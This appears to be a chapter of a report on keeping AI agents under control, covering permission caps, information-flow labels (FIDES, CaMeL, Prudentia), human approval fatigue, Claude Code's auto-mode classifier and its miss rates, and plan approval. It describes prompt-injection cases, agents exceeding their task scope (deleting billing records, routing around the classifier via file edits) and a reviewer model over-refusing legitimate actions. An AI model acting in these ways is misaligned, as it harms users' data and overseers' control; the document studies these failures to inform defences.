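A cap on spending limits the size of a loss, and a cap on the number of actions per hour limits its speed. The refund agent's ceiling of $5,000 a day limited how much it could lose, but a ceiling can also block legitimate payments. If a faulty batch of goods makes $6,000 of small refunds due in a day, the agent stops paying honest customers until somebody raises the ceiling. Caps also restrict only what they count. Deleting the billing records reduced the company's cloud fees, so a spending cap would not have stopped it. A limit of one deleted database per night would have protected the other databases but not the billing records, which the company needed.

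Staging an action means splitting it into a step the agent can take and a later step that makes it final. A coding agent's edits work this way if the project is under version control, which records each change so that people can review and undo it. The cloud agent could have switched the database off and left the deletion for later. Finance's next attempt to open it would have failed, and somebody would have complained while the records still existed.

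Deleting data in stages takes extra storage and time, and the delay has to suit how often the data is used. If the agent switches off a database after thirty idle days and deletes it thirty days later, it would still delete the billing records about a month before finance needed them again. Staging doesn't help once a secret has left the company's systems.

Backups protect against deletion only if the agent can't delete them too. The cloud agent's passwords opened both the database and its backups. Keeping the backups in a separate account that the agent had no password for would have protected them, but it would have required more storage and another account to manage. Cowork offers a milder safeguard by letting an agent read and write in a folder but not delete. The agent might still overwrite a file with bad data, so the operator also needs old versions. The file can't be restored from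 them if the last good version expires before anyone notices the damage.

### Labels on data

All these limits treat an action the same way regardless of what led to it. An agent that may send email can send any email, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an attacker can use that permission, through an injected instruction, to send out sensitive data in a plausible message. Information-flow control makes the permission depend on the data behind the action. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1970s, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI agents in a system called FIDES.

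Each piece of data carries two labels. The trust label is either trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an outsider could have written the data. The secrecy label lists the people who may read it. When the agent makes *z* out of *x* and *y*, the labels combine:

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Data derived from two sources gets the join of their labels, so it is trusted only if both sources are, and only people who may read both sources may read it. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two.

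Nobody can reliably trace which words in a language model's input influenced its output. FIDES therefore gives the output the combined label of all the text in the model's context. Once the text of a stranger's email enters the context, FIDES treats everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted.

Before each tool call, ordinary software outside the model compares the labels with a fixed policy. Let ℓ be the label on the decision to call the tool and ℓᵢ the label on its i-th argument, such as the recipient or text of a message. The policy sets a maximum π for the decision and a maximum πᵢ for each argument. The call goes ahead only if ℓ ⊑ π and every ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ, where ⊑ means "no more restrictive than". Otherwise, the software blocks the call or refers it to a person. Two policies cover most cases. One allows a consequential action only if the decision came from a trusted context, and the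 other allows data to leave only if every recipient may read it.

### An email task, step by step

Suppose a user tells the agent, "Summarise my last three emails about Project X and send the summary to my manager. If one of them asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar." One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to send the top email in the mailbox to a stranger. The task combines two of Costa and colleagues' examples.

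A simple agent with labels reads the emails straight into its context, which then becomes untrusted. If the hidden instruction works and the model proposes a message to the stranger, the policy blocks it. But the model also proposes the summary for the manager after reading the same emails, so the policy blocks that too, and the agent can't complete its task.

FIDES avoids the problem by hiding untrusted text from the main model. It stores the text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. A second model, called a quarantined model, can read the text but has no tools.

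| Step | What happens | Main model's context | Policy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request arrives | Trusted | None needed |
| 2 | The agent fetches three emails; FIDES stores their text in variable A | Trusted | Passes: reading is harmless |
| 3 | The quarantined model summarises A; the summary goes into variable B, labelled untrusted | Trusted | Passes |
| 4 | The agent sends B to the manager | Trusted | Passes: the decision and the recipient came from the user |
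| 5 | The quarantined model answers "Does A ask for a meeting?" with yes or no only | Trusted | Passes |
| 6 | The main model looks at the answer | Untrusted, but only by one yes or no | Passes |
| 7 | The quarantined model extracts the time and guests; the agent creates the event | Untrusted, but only by one yes or no | Passes if the policy tolerates a yes or no; otherwise the software blocks the call or asks the user |

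The hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything. It could still make the summary false or empty, and the manager would receive it anyway. The meeting's time and guests also come from an email, so a stranger could choose them. An operator can also require an action's arguments to come from trusted sources, but the agent would then have to ask before adding any meeting from an email.

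Secrecy works in a similar way. If the manager received only two of the three emails, she is not an approved reader of the summary, and a strict policy would stop step 4. The guarantee covers only direct flows of data, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about what it has read. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would rule out nearly every visible action after the agent has read a secret.

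### The cost in completed tasks, and CaMeL

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines 97 user tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office systems with prompt-injection attacks. Against an undefended agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded. With FIDES's policies switched on, the benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks. The researchers read those cases and concluded that none had succeeded. Some of them involved actions that the policy had blocked.

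The agents completed far fewer tasks under the policies. The undefended agent finished 98.8% of the banking tasks when nobody attacked it. Adding labels and policies to the same agent cut that to 37.5%, and FIDES reached 52.5%. On the Slack tasks, the corresponding figures were 93.3%, 20.0% and 47.6%. Some of the loss was intended, since many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file that an attacker could have written. Some occurred because the model used variables poorly. On the travel tasks, FIDES's completion rate rose from 41% to 68% with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model.

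CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools, while a quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and a policy allows or denies each call. The planning model never receives the results, so the plan can't depend on them, and CaMeL can't handle a request such as "do whatever is on the to-do list in this email". FIDES can attempt this request with a person's approval because it can let the main model open a variable, though doing so makes the context untrusted. CaMeL's planner also has to write code for tool results it hasn't seen, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL agents needed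 the exact format of every result documented in advance to be reasonably useful.

Citing the FIDES and CaMeL papers, Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, report that such defences reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it gives the defended agent no human help but lets the undefended agent take every consequential action freely, as if a person had approved each one. Many real products ask a person before such actions. If nobody is there to approve, an agent that must ask every time completes only 24% to 35% of the tasks, depending on the model.

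### A planner that takes the policy into account

Kolluri and colleagues therefore compare agents by their autonomy (the share of consequential actions that need no approval), for which they use two related measures. The first is the total number of approvals needed across all completed tasks. The second is the completion rate with at most *k* approvals per task:

TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with no more than *k* approvals) / (all tasks)

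TCR@0 measures work done with no human help, while TCR@∞ is the ordinary benchmark score.

Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, uses FIDES's enforcement unchanged but plans differently. Each tool's description includes its policy, so the model can predict which calls will fail. Before opening a variable, the model is supposed to call a planning tool, explain why it needs the contents and list the actions it intends to take afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which relabels it as trusted. If a harmless email lists ten chores, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. Prudentia has no equivalent for secret data, because whether to release a secret depends too much on the situation.

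The evaluation compared Prudentia with FIDES and with a basic agent run with and without labels. Without labels, a person has to approve every consequential action. These are the AgentDojo averages over five runs for the newest and oldest models.

| Model | Agent | Completed, unlimited approvals | Total approvals | Completed, no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Basic | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
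| GPT-5 | Basic with labels | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 72.2% | 59.4 | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o | Basic with labels | 72.2% | 39.4 | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 56.3% | 7.8 | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o | Prudentia | 61.4% | 23.8 | 42.5% |

With GPT-5, the basic agent needed about three approvals for every four tasks it completed. Prudentia needed about one for every eleven and completed more tasks. GPT-4o handled the extra planning badly, and with it Prudentia needed three times as many approvals as FIDES and completed fewer tasks than the basic agent. Under Prudentia, two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, fell in between, completing about 59% of the tasks with no approvals. Prudentia therefore depends on a capable model, and current models are well ahead of GPT-5.

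The second benchmark, WASP, has agents post a comment or upvote a post on simulated websites that contain injected instructions. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But these tasks are easy for this kind of defence, because the agent never has to read untrusted text to decide what to do next.

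Prudentia uses far more computing than the basic agent with labels. With GPT-4o, it cost roughly four to ten times as much per AgentDojo task, although the average stayed under seven US cents. Some approvals are also harder than others, which a count of approvals doesn't show. When a person endorses a long email, the software treats all of it as trusted, including any hidden instruction she missed. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person decides correctly and leave the design of the screen she sees to future work.

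### Who writes the policies

A fixed policy protects an agent only if its rules are sound and the data is labelled correctly. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so their labels covered every attack in the test. Operators have no such list of the attacks they will face. If an operator wrongly labels a shared folder as trusted, the policy's mathematical guarantees don't protect against attacks through that folder.

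Defenders can reply that the work is smaller than it looks. Costa and colleagues needed only three general policies for all the tools in the benchmark, and an email's senders and recipients already show who may read it. Software can also write the rules. *AgentArmor* (2025) describes Progent, a system that generates a policy for each task from the user's request and updates it as tool results come in. This saves labour, but if a language model generates the policy, the operator again depends on a model's judgement, and injections arrive through tool results. General, human-written rules that default to "untrusted" seem safer, though they cause more interruptions.

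### Permissions and labels that spread

Permissions also tend to grow. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. Individual users also widen permissions when they write broad rules to avoid being asked for approval. Short-lived credentials partly address this because someone has to renew each permission, but people may start renewing them without thinking.

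Labels that track secret data become more restrictive as an agent works. Once an agent has read one secret file, everything it later produces is marked secret, and the policy blocks more and more harmless work. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this "label creep" in groups of agents, without language models, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They measured the share of tool calls that the secret label affected. Direct links between agents reduced the share, because messages no longer passed through intermediaries and contaminated them. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. But even an ideal layout left much of the problem, and they conclude that such systems also need a safe way to remove labels. A person or a rule has to justify each removal, so these decisions use up some of the attention that labels save.

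### Permitted but wrong

A policy can also let a bad action through even when it works as designed. Information-flow control, like the Rule of Two, would have let the agent delete the billing records, because the access logs were trusted data and the instruction came from the engineer. Kolluri and colleagues say their method replaces human approval only as a defence against attacks, since it can't stop a model from misreading a task.

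Operators can cover more failures by combining limits that fail in different ways. Labels would have missed the cloud agent's error, but a protected backup would have made it easy to undo. Labels can often prevent a leak, which a backup can't reverse. Neither would stop a false summary from reaching the manager. Whatever limits are set in advance, the operator still depends on the model getting the summary right or the manager noticing that it's wrong.

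### Several agents together

Limits on each agent may not limit a group of them. If ten refund agents each have a ceiling of $5,000 a day, the shop can lose $50,000 a day, so the ceiling should apply to the account they share. Splitting up access has a similar weakness. One agent may hold private data but have no internet connection, while another browses the web but holds no private data. If they can exchange messages, together they have the lethal trifecta that neither has alone.

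The technical answer is to extend the limits to messages between agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* does this with a version of CaMeL that restricts communication between agents. Running CaMeL separately inside each agent does not restrict that communication. The receiving agent also has to take the source of a message into account. Anthropic warns that if a main agent trusts a helper agent's report more than the web page behind it, an attacker can use the helper to make an injection look trustworthy. Covering every link takes more work as the group grows. If every agent can talk to every other, five agents have 10 links and twenty have 190. In Gregory and colleagues' simulation, adding agents reduced label creep but left more links to monitor.

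A company can put all its own agents under one policy, but its agents increasingly deal with those of customers and suppliers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that some failures arise between these agents, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. A shop can label a message as secret before its agent sends it to a supplier's agent, but it can't make the supplier's software treat the message as secret. It can refuse to send the message, or agree on shared rules with the supplier and rely on the supplier to enforce them.

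## Approving actions one by one, and letting a classifier approve them

Limits set in advance leave some actions undecided, and many agents refer those to a person. In a coding agent with manual approval, the sequence is as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as a shell command (a line of text that makes the computer run a program).
2. The software compares the action with its rules. A deny rule blocks it, and an allow rule lets it run without a question.
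3. If no rule settles the matter, the software pauses the agent and shows the person an approval prompt.
4. The person allows the action once, allows it and tells the software not to ask again about similar ones, or refuses.
5. An approved action runs at once. After a refusal, the agent has to find another way or stop.

Formally, the operator has complete control over every action that reaches step 3, but to use that control she has to work out what the command will do, remember what she asked for, and know enough about the agent's earlier steps to judge whether this one fits. The approval prompt is often little help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, notes that prompts show commands and not their effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. User review played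 a part in 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without asking, and in 31 the prompt had shown the user too little information.

Some requests look harmless even to a person who understands the command. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so the person can see the problem only by connecting the request with the agent's earlier step.

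Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each made twelve decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests when the prompt gave a short description of the action, 43% when it gave the exact details, and 33% when it added the user's original instructions and a full log. They approved 24% when the prompt also stated the combined consequence of the facts in the log, although the difference between 33% and 24% could be due to chance. So better prompts help, mostly by supplying information, but they take longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds with the stated consequence, and an operator who faces hundreds of prompts a day is unlikely to spend that long on each.

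### Why people stop reading

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many approval prompts. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it properly, and it can affect even the first prompt of the day. Both are understandable, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a person who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time, and careful reading almost never finds a problem.

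In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Nearly all of those commands may have deserved approval, so the figure alone doesn't prove inattention. The settings people choose are stronger evidence that many have largely stopped approving commands one by one, though they still can. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow programs such as Python that can run arbitrary code, which permits nearly as much. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. In addition, 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

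In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. These developers don't seem to be careless about everything, since the figure was still 61% among developers who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of the rest). Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. The sample was not representative, and people may misreport their own habits.

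A long record of approvals is a poor guide to what someone wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure rather than growing trust. Software that learns from these approvals could start automatically allowing actions that a person approved out of habit when tired.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

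Anthropic also measured whether people notice a dangerous command when one appears. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but no dangerous command ever ran.

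The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated reviewer, which blocked 937, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode had allowed. Both therefore blocked 137, and neither blocked 110. If a tester had also reviewed everything auto mode allowed, the total blocked would have risen only from 937 to 943, so a person who reviews commands like the average tester adds almost nothing to the classifier.

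Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, and may reasonably have assumed that a bad command couldn't do much harm in a throwaway environment. A developer with a live database would probably look harder. But Anthropic describes the swapped command as clearly dangerous, so it should have been fairly easy to spot. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

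Other researchers have found people doing better. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught 45% of unsafe requests even with the barest prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Those asked to approve each action blocked 60% of the ones that went beyond the assigned tasks. But 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's study went too far, and half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe. People who keep finding problems have a reason to keep looking. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous prompt among dozens, which is closer to ordinary work. Both studies differ from Anthropic's in too many other ways to show that rarity explains the gap. The 13.6% is best read as a sign of how badly routine approval can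 fail, not as a measure of what a careful engineer would catch.

### Ten dangerous commands in ten thousand

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous, and the reviewers perform as they did in Anthropic's study.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped | Dangerous commands that run | Harmless commands blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, average rate | 1.4 | 8.6 | Not measured |
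| Person after 50 or more prompts | 0.5 | 9.5 | Not measured |
| Auto mode | 8.9 | 1.1 | 40 |

The figure of 40 comes from a separate test, in which auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. People reject about 3% of prompts in ordinary use, which would be 300 out of 10,000, but many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with danger. A person would need about 45 hours to read all 10,000 prompts at 16 seconds each.

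Auto mode stops nine dangerous commands but still lets one run. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the command deletes, say, a scratch file or the only copy of the billing records. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points to the 11% it missed.

Of the roughly 49 commands that auto mode blocks, only about 9 are dangerous. A person could easily read 49 requests, so the classifier could screen everything and refer the doubtful cases to the operator. Yan tested a design like that. A model reviewed the 18 actions, let 8 through and referred 10 to the participants, including all 7 that went too far. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people stricter. Participants approved 46% of those 7 actions, compared with 40% among people who had to approve everything. Some of the approvals were reasonable enough, such as letting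 the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

### How auto mode works

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a preview in March 2026 and advised people to use it in isolated environments. In August it became the default on most subscription plans, and according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it is now the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in a popular code editor. Two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code, have similar automated reviewers.

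The operator's deny rules still apply first. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the project folder then go ahead without review, since version control can usually undo the edits. Most other actions go to the classifier, a language model separate from the agent. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and removes almost everything else. It removes the agent's explanations because they could sway the classifier, and the results of tool calls because they can contain injected instructions. As a result, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic has since added a few facts to the classifier's input, such as whether a code repository is public.

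The classifier works in two stages. A fast check answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. The classifier applies more than twenty default rules against actions such as mass deletion, switching off logs or using credentials the agent happened to find. It also judges what the user has authorised, and anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised. For example, "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

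After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route, so a wrong block usually leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. If it is running without an interface for asking, it shuts down. Some actions are subject to hard denials, which the user can't override by asking. One hard denial covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command herself.

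Auto mode might have blocked the deletion of the billing records, because deleting a database is irreversible and the engineer never named that database. But she told the agent to clear out whatever was unused, and the classifier is known to accept general permissions like this too readily.

### Its error rates

At launch, Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. Because the last set is so small, its result is compatible with a miss rate from about 9% to 30%.

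In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is a large improvement for people who skip permission checks but arguably worse for people who review every action carefully. It still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems by hand.

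Later figures are better, but they measure different things. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. When Apollo tested it again, the miss rate had fallen from 12% to 7%, though the test included attacks Anthropic had seen. In a separate set that Anthropic had not seen, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so most of the improvement carried over to new attacks.

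Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only sessions from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm means damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

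Nobody assigned these users to a mode at random, and they may well choose manual approval for risky tasks, as Anthropic advises. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories for Anthropic, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each action by hand when a session touches production systems. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual review works well. Auto mode suits long tasks, which give an agent more chances to do damage, and this biases the comparison in the other direction. The comparison also leaves out how often each mode produces a flagged session. It gives some reassurance that auto mode isn't causing many accidents, but it can't show that auto mode prevents them.

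### Outside tests with ambiguous requests

Researchers outside Anthropic have found much higher miss rates on requests that leave the limits of a task unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent test, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. The user's aim was clear in each task, but the request left some doubt about which objects the agent could touch or how risky the work was. Auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which skip the classifier, and agents sometimes used such edits to get the same effect as a command. Among the actions the classifier did review, it missed 70% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 32% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues say their results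 don't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because they deliberately chose hard cases.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks in November on newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*).

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
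| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three reviewers was significantly more likely to block a bad action than a good one. Stronger models from the same vendors didn't fix this, and more information generally didn't either. Codex's reviewer did worst, although it can read tool results and look things up.

Yang and colleagues found that the classifiers missed these actions mainly because the requests left out the limits. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of work tickets. The agent was supposed to delete only the user's own files, but the user hadn't said so. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A human reviewer with the same text would also have had to guess. The miss rates are therefore not evidence that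 the classifiers reason badly, since no reviewer can reliably enforce a limit that the operator hasn't stated. Unstated limits are common because people rarely spell out everything they take for granted.

When the researchers added one sentence stating which objects the task covered, the reviewers did far better on the same actions. Claude Code's miss rate on the recorded actions fell to 8%, from 67% in a repeat of the original test, and its wrong blocks fell from 42% to 2%. Codex missed 20% to 26% and Qwen Code 20%. In some of Codex's remaining errors, its reviewer identified an action as unauthorised but approved it anyway, usually because the harm looked small or reversible.

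### Who holds control when a model approves

An operator who switches to auto mode no longer decides on single actions, but she arguably keeps control, as a manager does after appointing a deputy. She can forbid whole classes of action with deny rules, describe which systems count as trusted, and return to manual approval at any moment. The classifier is also supposed to take its authority from her words, and some evidence suggests it does. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, tested auto mode on a set of tool calls by placing the instruction for each in the agent's background instructions. When the researchers put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. If the operator was approving 97% of prompts before and catching one dangerous command in seven, she had little effective control to lose, even though she formally controlled each action.

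The same deference can be a weakness, because it gives her little protection from her own mistakes or from text that somebody tricks her into pasting. The vendor, Anthropic, still makes many of the decisions that matter. It writes the fixed part of the classifier's instructions, trains the model and chooses how strict it is. The second stage cuts wrong blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raises the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. A hospital and a games studio might each want a different balance, but neither had a say in this one. They can add rules but can't inspect how the classifier applies them.

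Changing the reviewer model can also change what an operator's agents may do. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's usual reviewer with Claude Opus 5.5, it refused to give any verdicts at the second stage, and the software treats a refusal as a block. On one set of 224 legitimate actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134. This was an experiment, not a product release, but an operator who relies on a vendor's reviewer is exposed to similar changes. In each of the three products, the agent and the reviewer also came from the same vendor, so they may miss the same problems.

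Control is also split within a company, between the organisation and its developers. According to Anthropic's documentation for administrators, a developer's allow entry can override the organisation's ordinary block rules, because the classifier evaluates the two together. The only rules a developer cannot override are deny rules in the centrally managed settings.

The two views are compatible because they concern different actions. When a command plainly conflicts with what the operator asked, a classifier that stops nine in ten such commands carries out her wishes better than she does when she is tired and approving each one by hand. When the case is unclear, auto mode leaves a model trained by the vendor to decide what she would have wanted. She can take back some of those decisions by stating the limits she can foresee and put into words. Vorwerck describes a manager at Garner Health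 who set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, because he didn't want an agent speaking for him.

### Approving the plan instead of the action

Some agents present a plan before they start and ask the user to approve all of it at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this among the ways to reduce approval fatigue, since one decision replaces many. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions.

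An operator will probably read a plan more carefully than a prompt for a single command. The plan arrives while she is still thinking about the task, and it describes the work in ordinary language, so she can compare it with her aims without decoding a command. Rejecting it wastes little work because the agent hasn't done anything yet. She also has more reason to read it, because she finds something to change in about two plans out of five, whereas someone reading prompts for single commands almost never does. And there is less to read. If the 10,000 commands belonged to 100 tasks, spending five minutes on each plan would take a little over eight hours, instead of 45 hours for the individual commands.

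But the 39% doesn't measure safety. A user may reject a plan because she prefers another design or has changed her mind, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous. To find out whether people catch danger in plans, somebody would have to repeat the 1,053-tester experiment with a dangerous step hidden in a plan. People might well approve a long plan as reflexively as they approve individual actions.

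The best evidence for deciding in advance is Yang and colleagues' sentence about scope, which improved the reviewers' decisions and also changed what the agents tried to do. When the three agents reran all 128 tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, the researchers wrote those sentences from the answer key, so they included every limit, while a real operator will forget some.

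Yan's results seem to count against deciding early. One group of participants set standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far, the worst result of the three groups. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 excessive actions that ran, 133 ran because a participant had approved them. They were setting rules for whole categories with no particular task in view, and it is harder to say in general whether an agent may delete things than to say which files it may delete tonight. Deciding early seems to help when the decision is specific enough to settle later cases.

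Plan approval also needs a way to hold the agent to the plan. During an open-ended task, the agent may learn something that gives it good reason to change course. Wu and colleagues found that 59% of developers who step in when an agent changes more than they requested also want it to check in when it departs from the original plan, compared with 34% of other developers. A classifier could check for such departures, and comparing an action with a written plan should be easier than guessing what a vague request allows. The plan would also need limits on totals, like the refund agent's daily ceiling. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attacker could avoid the approval prompts by splitting a payment into small pieces, but a limit on the total prevented this.

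For the cloud clean-up, the engineer would have reviewed a one-page list of what the agent meant to delete and why, instead of a few hundred prompts. She could easily have approved deleting the billing records along with everything else, so the list would have saved them only if she had also sent it to finance.

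## Watching an agent and stepping in

After approving a plan, an operator can let the agent run and interrupt only when something looks wrong. This approach, called supervision by exception, keeps most of autonomy's savings in effort. Some products require it for sensitive work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a "watch mode" in OpenAI's web agent, Operator, which required a person to actively supervise it on sites such as email. Whether watching gives a person effective control depends first of all on time.

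### The timing condition

To stop a harmful action, the operator has to notice a sign of it, understand what the sign means and act. She can succeed only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < intervention window

An operator has to step in while someone can still undo the action. Suppose a coding agent is working on an online shop's website, and its operator checks the log every 30 minutes. At 2:00 pm the agent edits a file and gets the delivery charges wrong. Anyone can restore the old file before 5:00, when the shop publishes the new version and customers start paying the wrong amounts. The agent also notes in the log that it will delete a folder of product photographs that has no backup. It deletes the folder 20 seconds later, probably before the operator has seen the note.

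| | File edit | Deletion after 20 seconds | Deletion after an hour's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | Up to 30 min | Up to 30 min | Up to 30 min |
| Time to understand | 10 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Time to act | 1 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Total | Up to 41 min | Up to 36 min | Up to 36 min |
| Intervention window | 180 min | 20 seconds | 60 min |
| In time? | Yes | No | Yes |

She has plenty of time to deal with the edit, but no time to stop the deletion of the photographs. Even if she sees the log entry as soon as it appears, she needs five minutes to find out whether anyone uses the folder. Holding the deletion for an hour would give her enough time to check. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that agents prefer drafts, dry runs and recycle bins to final actions where the task permits.

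If she checks only every two hours, she can no longer be sure of acting in time. She has to look within the first 54 minutes of the hour's delay, because understanding and acting take the other six. If the log entry is equally likely to appear at any moment between two checks, her chance of being in time is 54 in 120, or 45%. The file edit is still safe, since the total comes to at most 131 minutes.

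Watching the log live would save the photographs only if she paused the agent first and worked out the problem afterwards. If she needs five seconds to notice and two to press pause, she stops the deletion with 13 seconds to spare and can then investigate for as long as she likes. But she has to pause on suspicion alone, and many of those pauses will be unnecessary.

The time an operator has to step in can also shrink as companies connect more agents. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that when agents delegate to one another, there is less time between a failure and its consequences.

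### How often people interrupt

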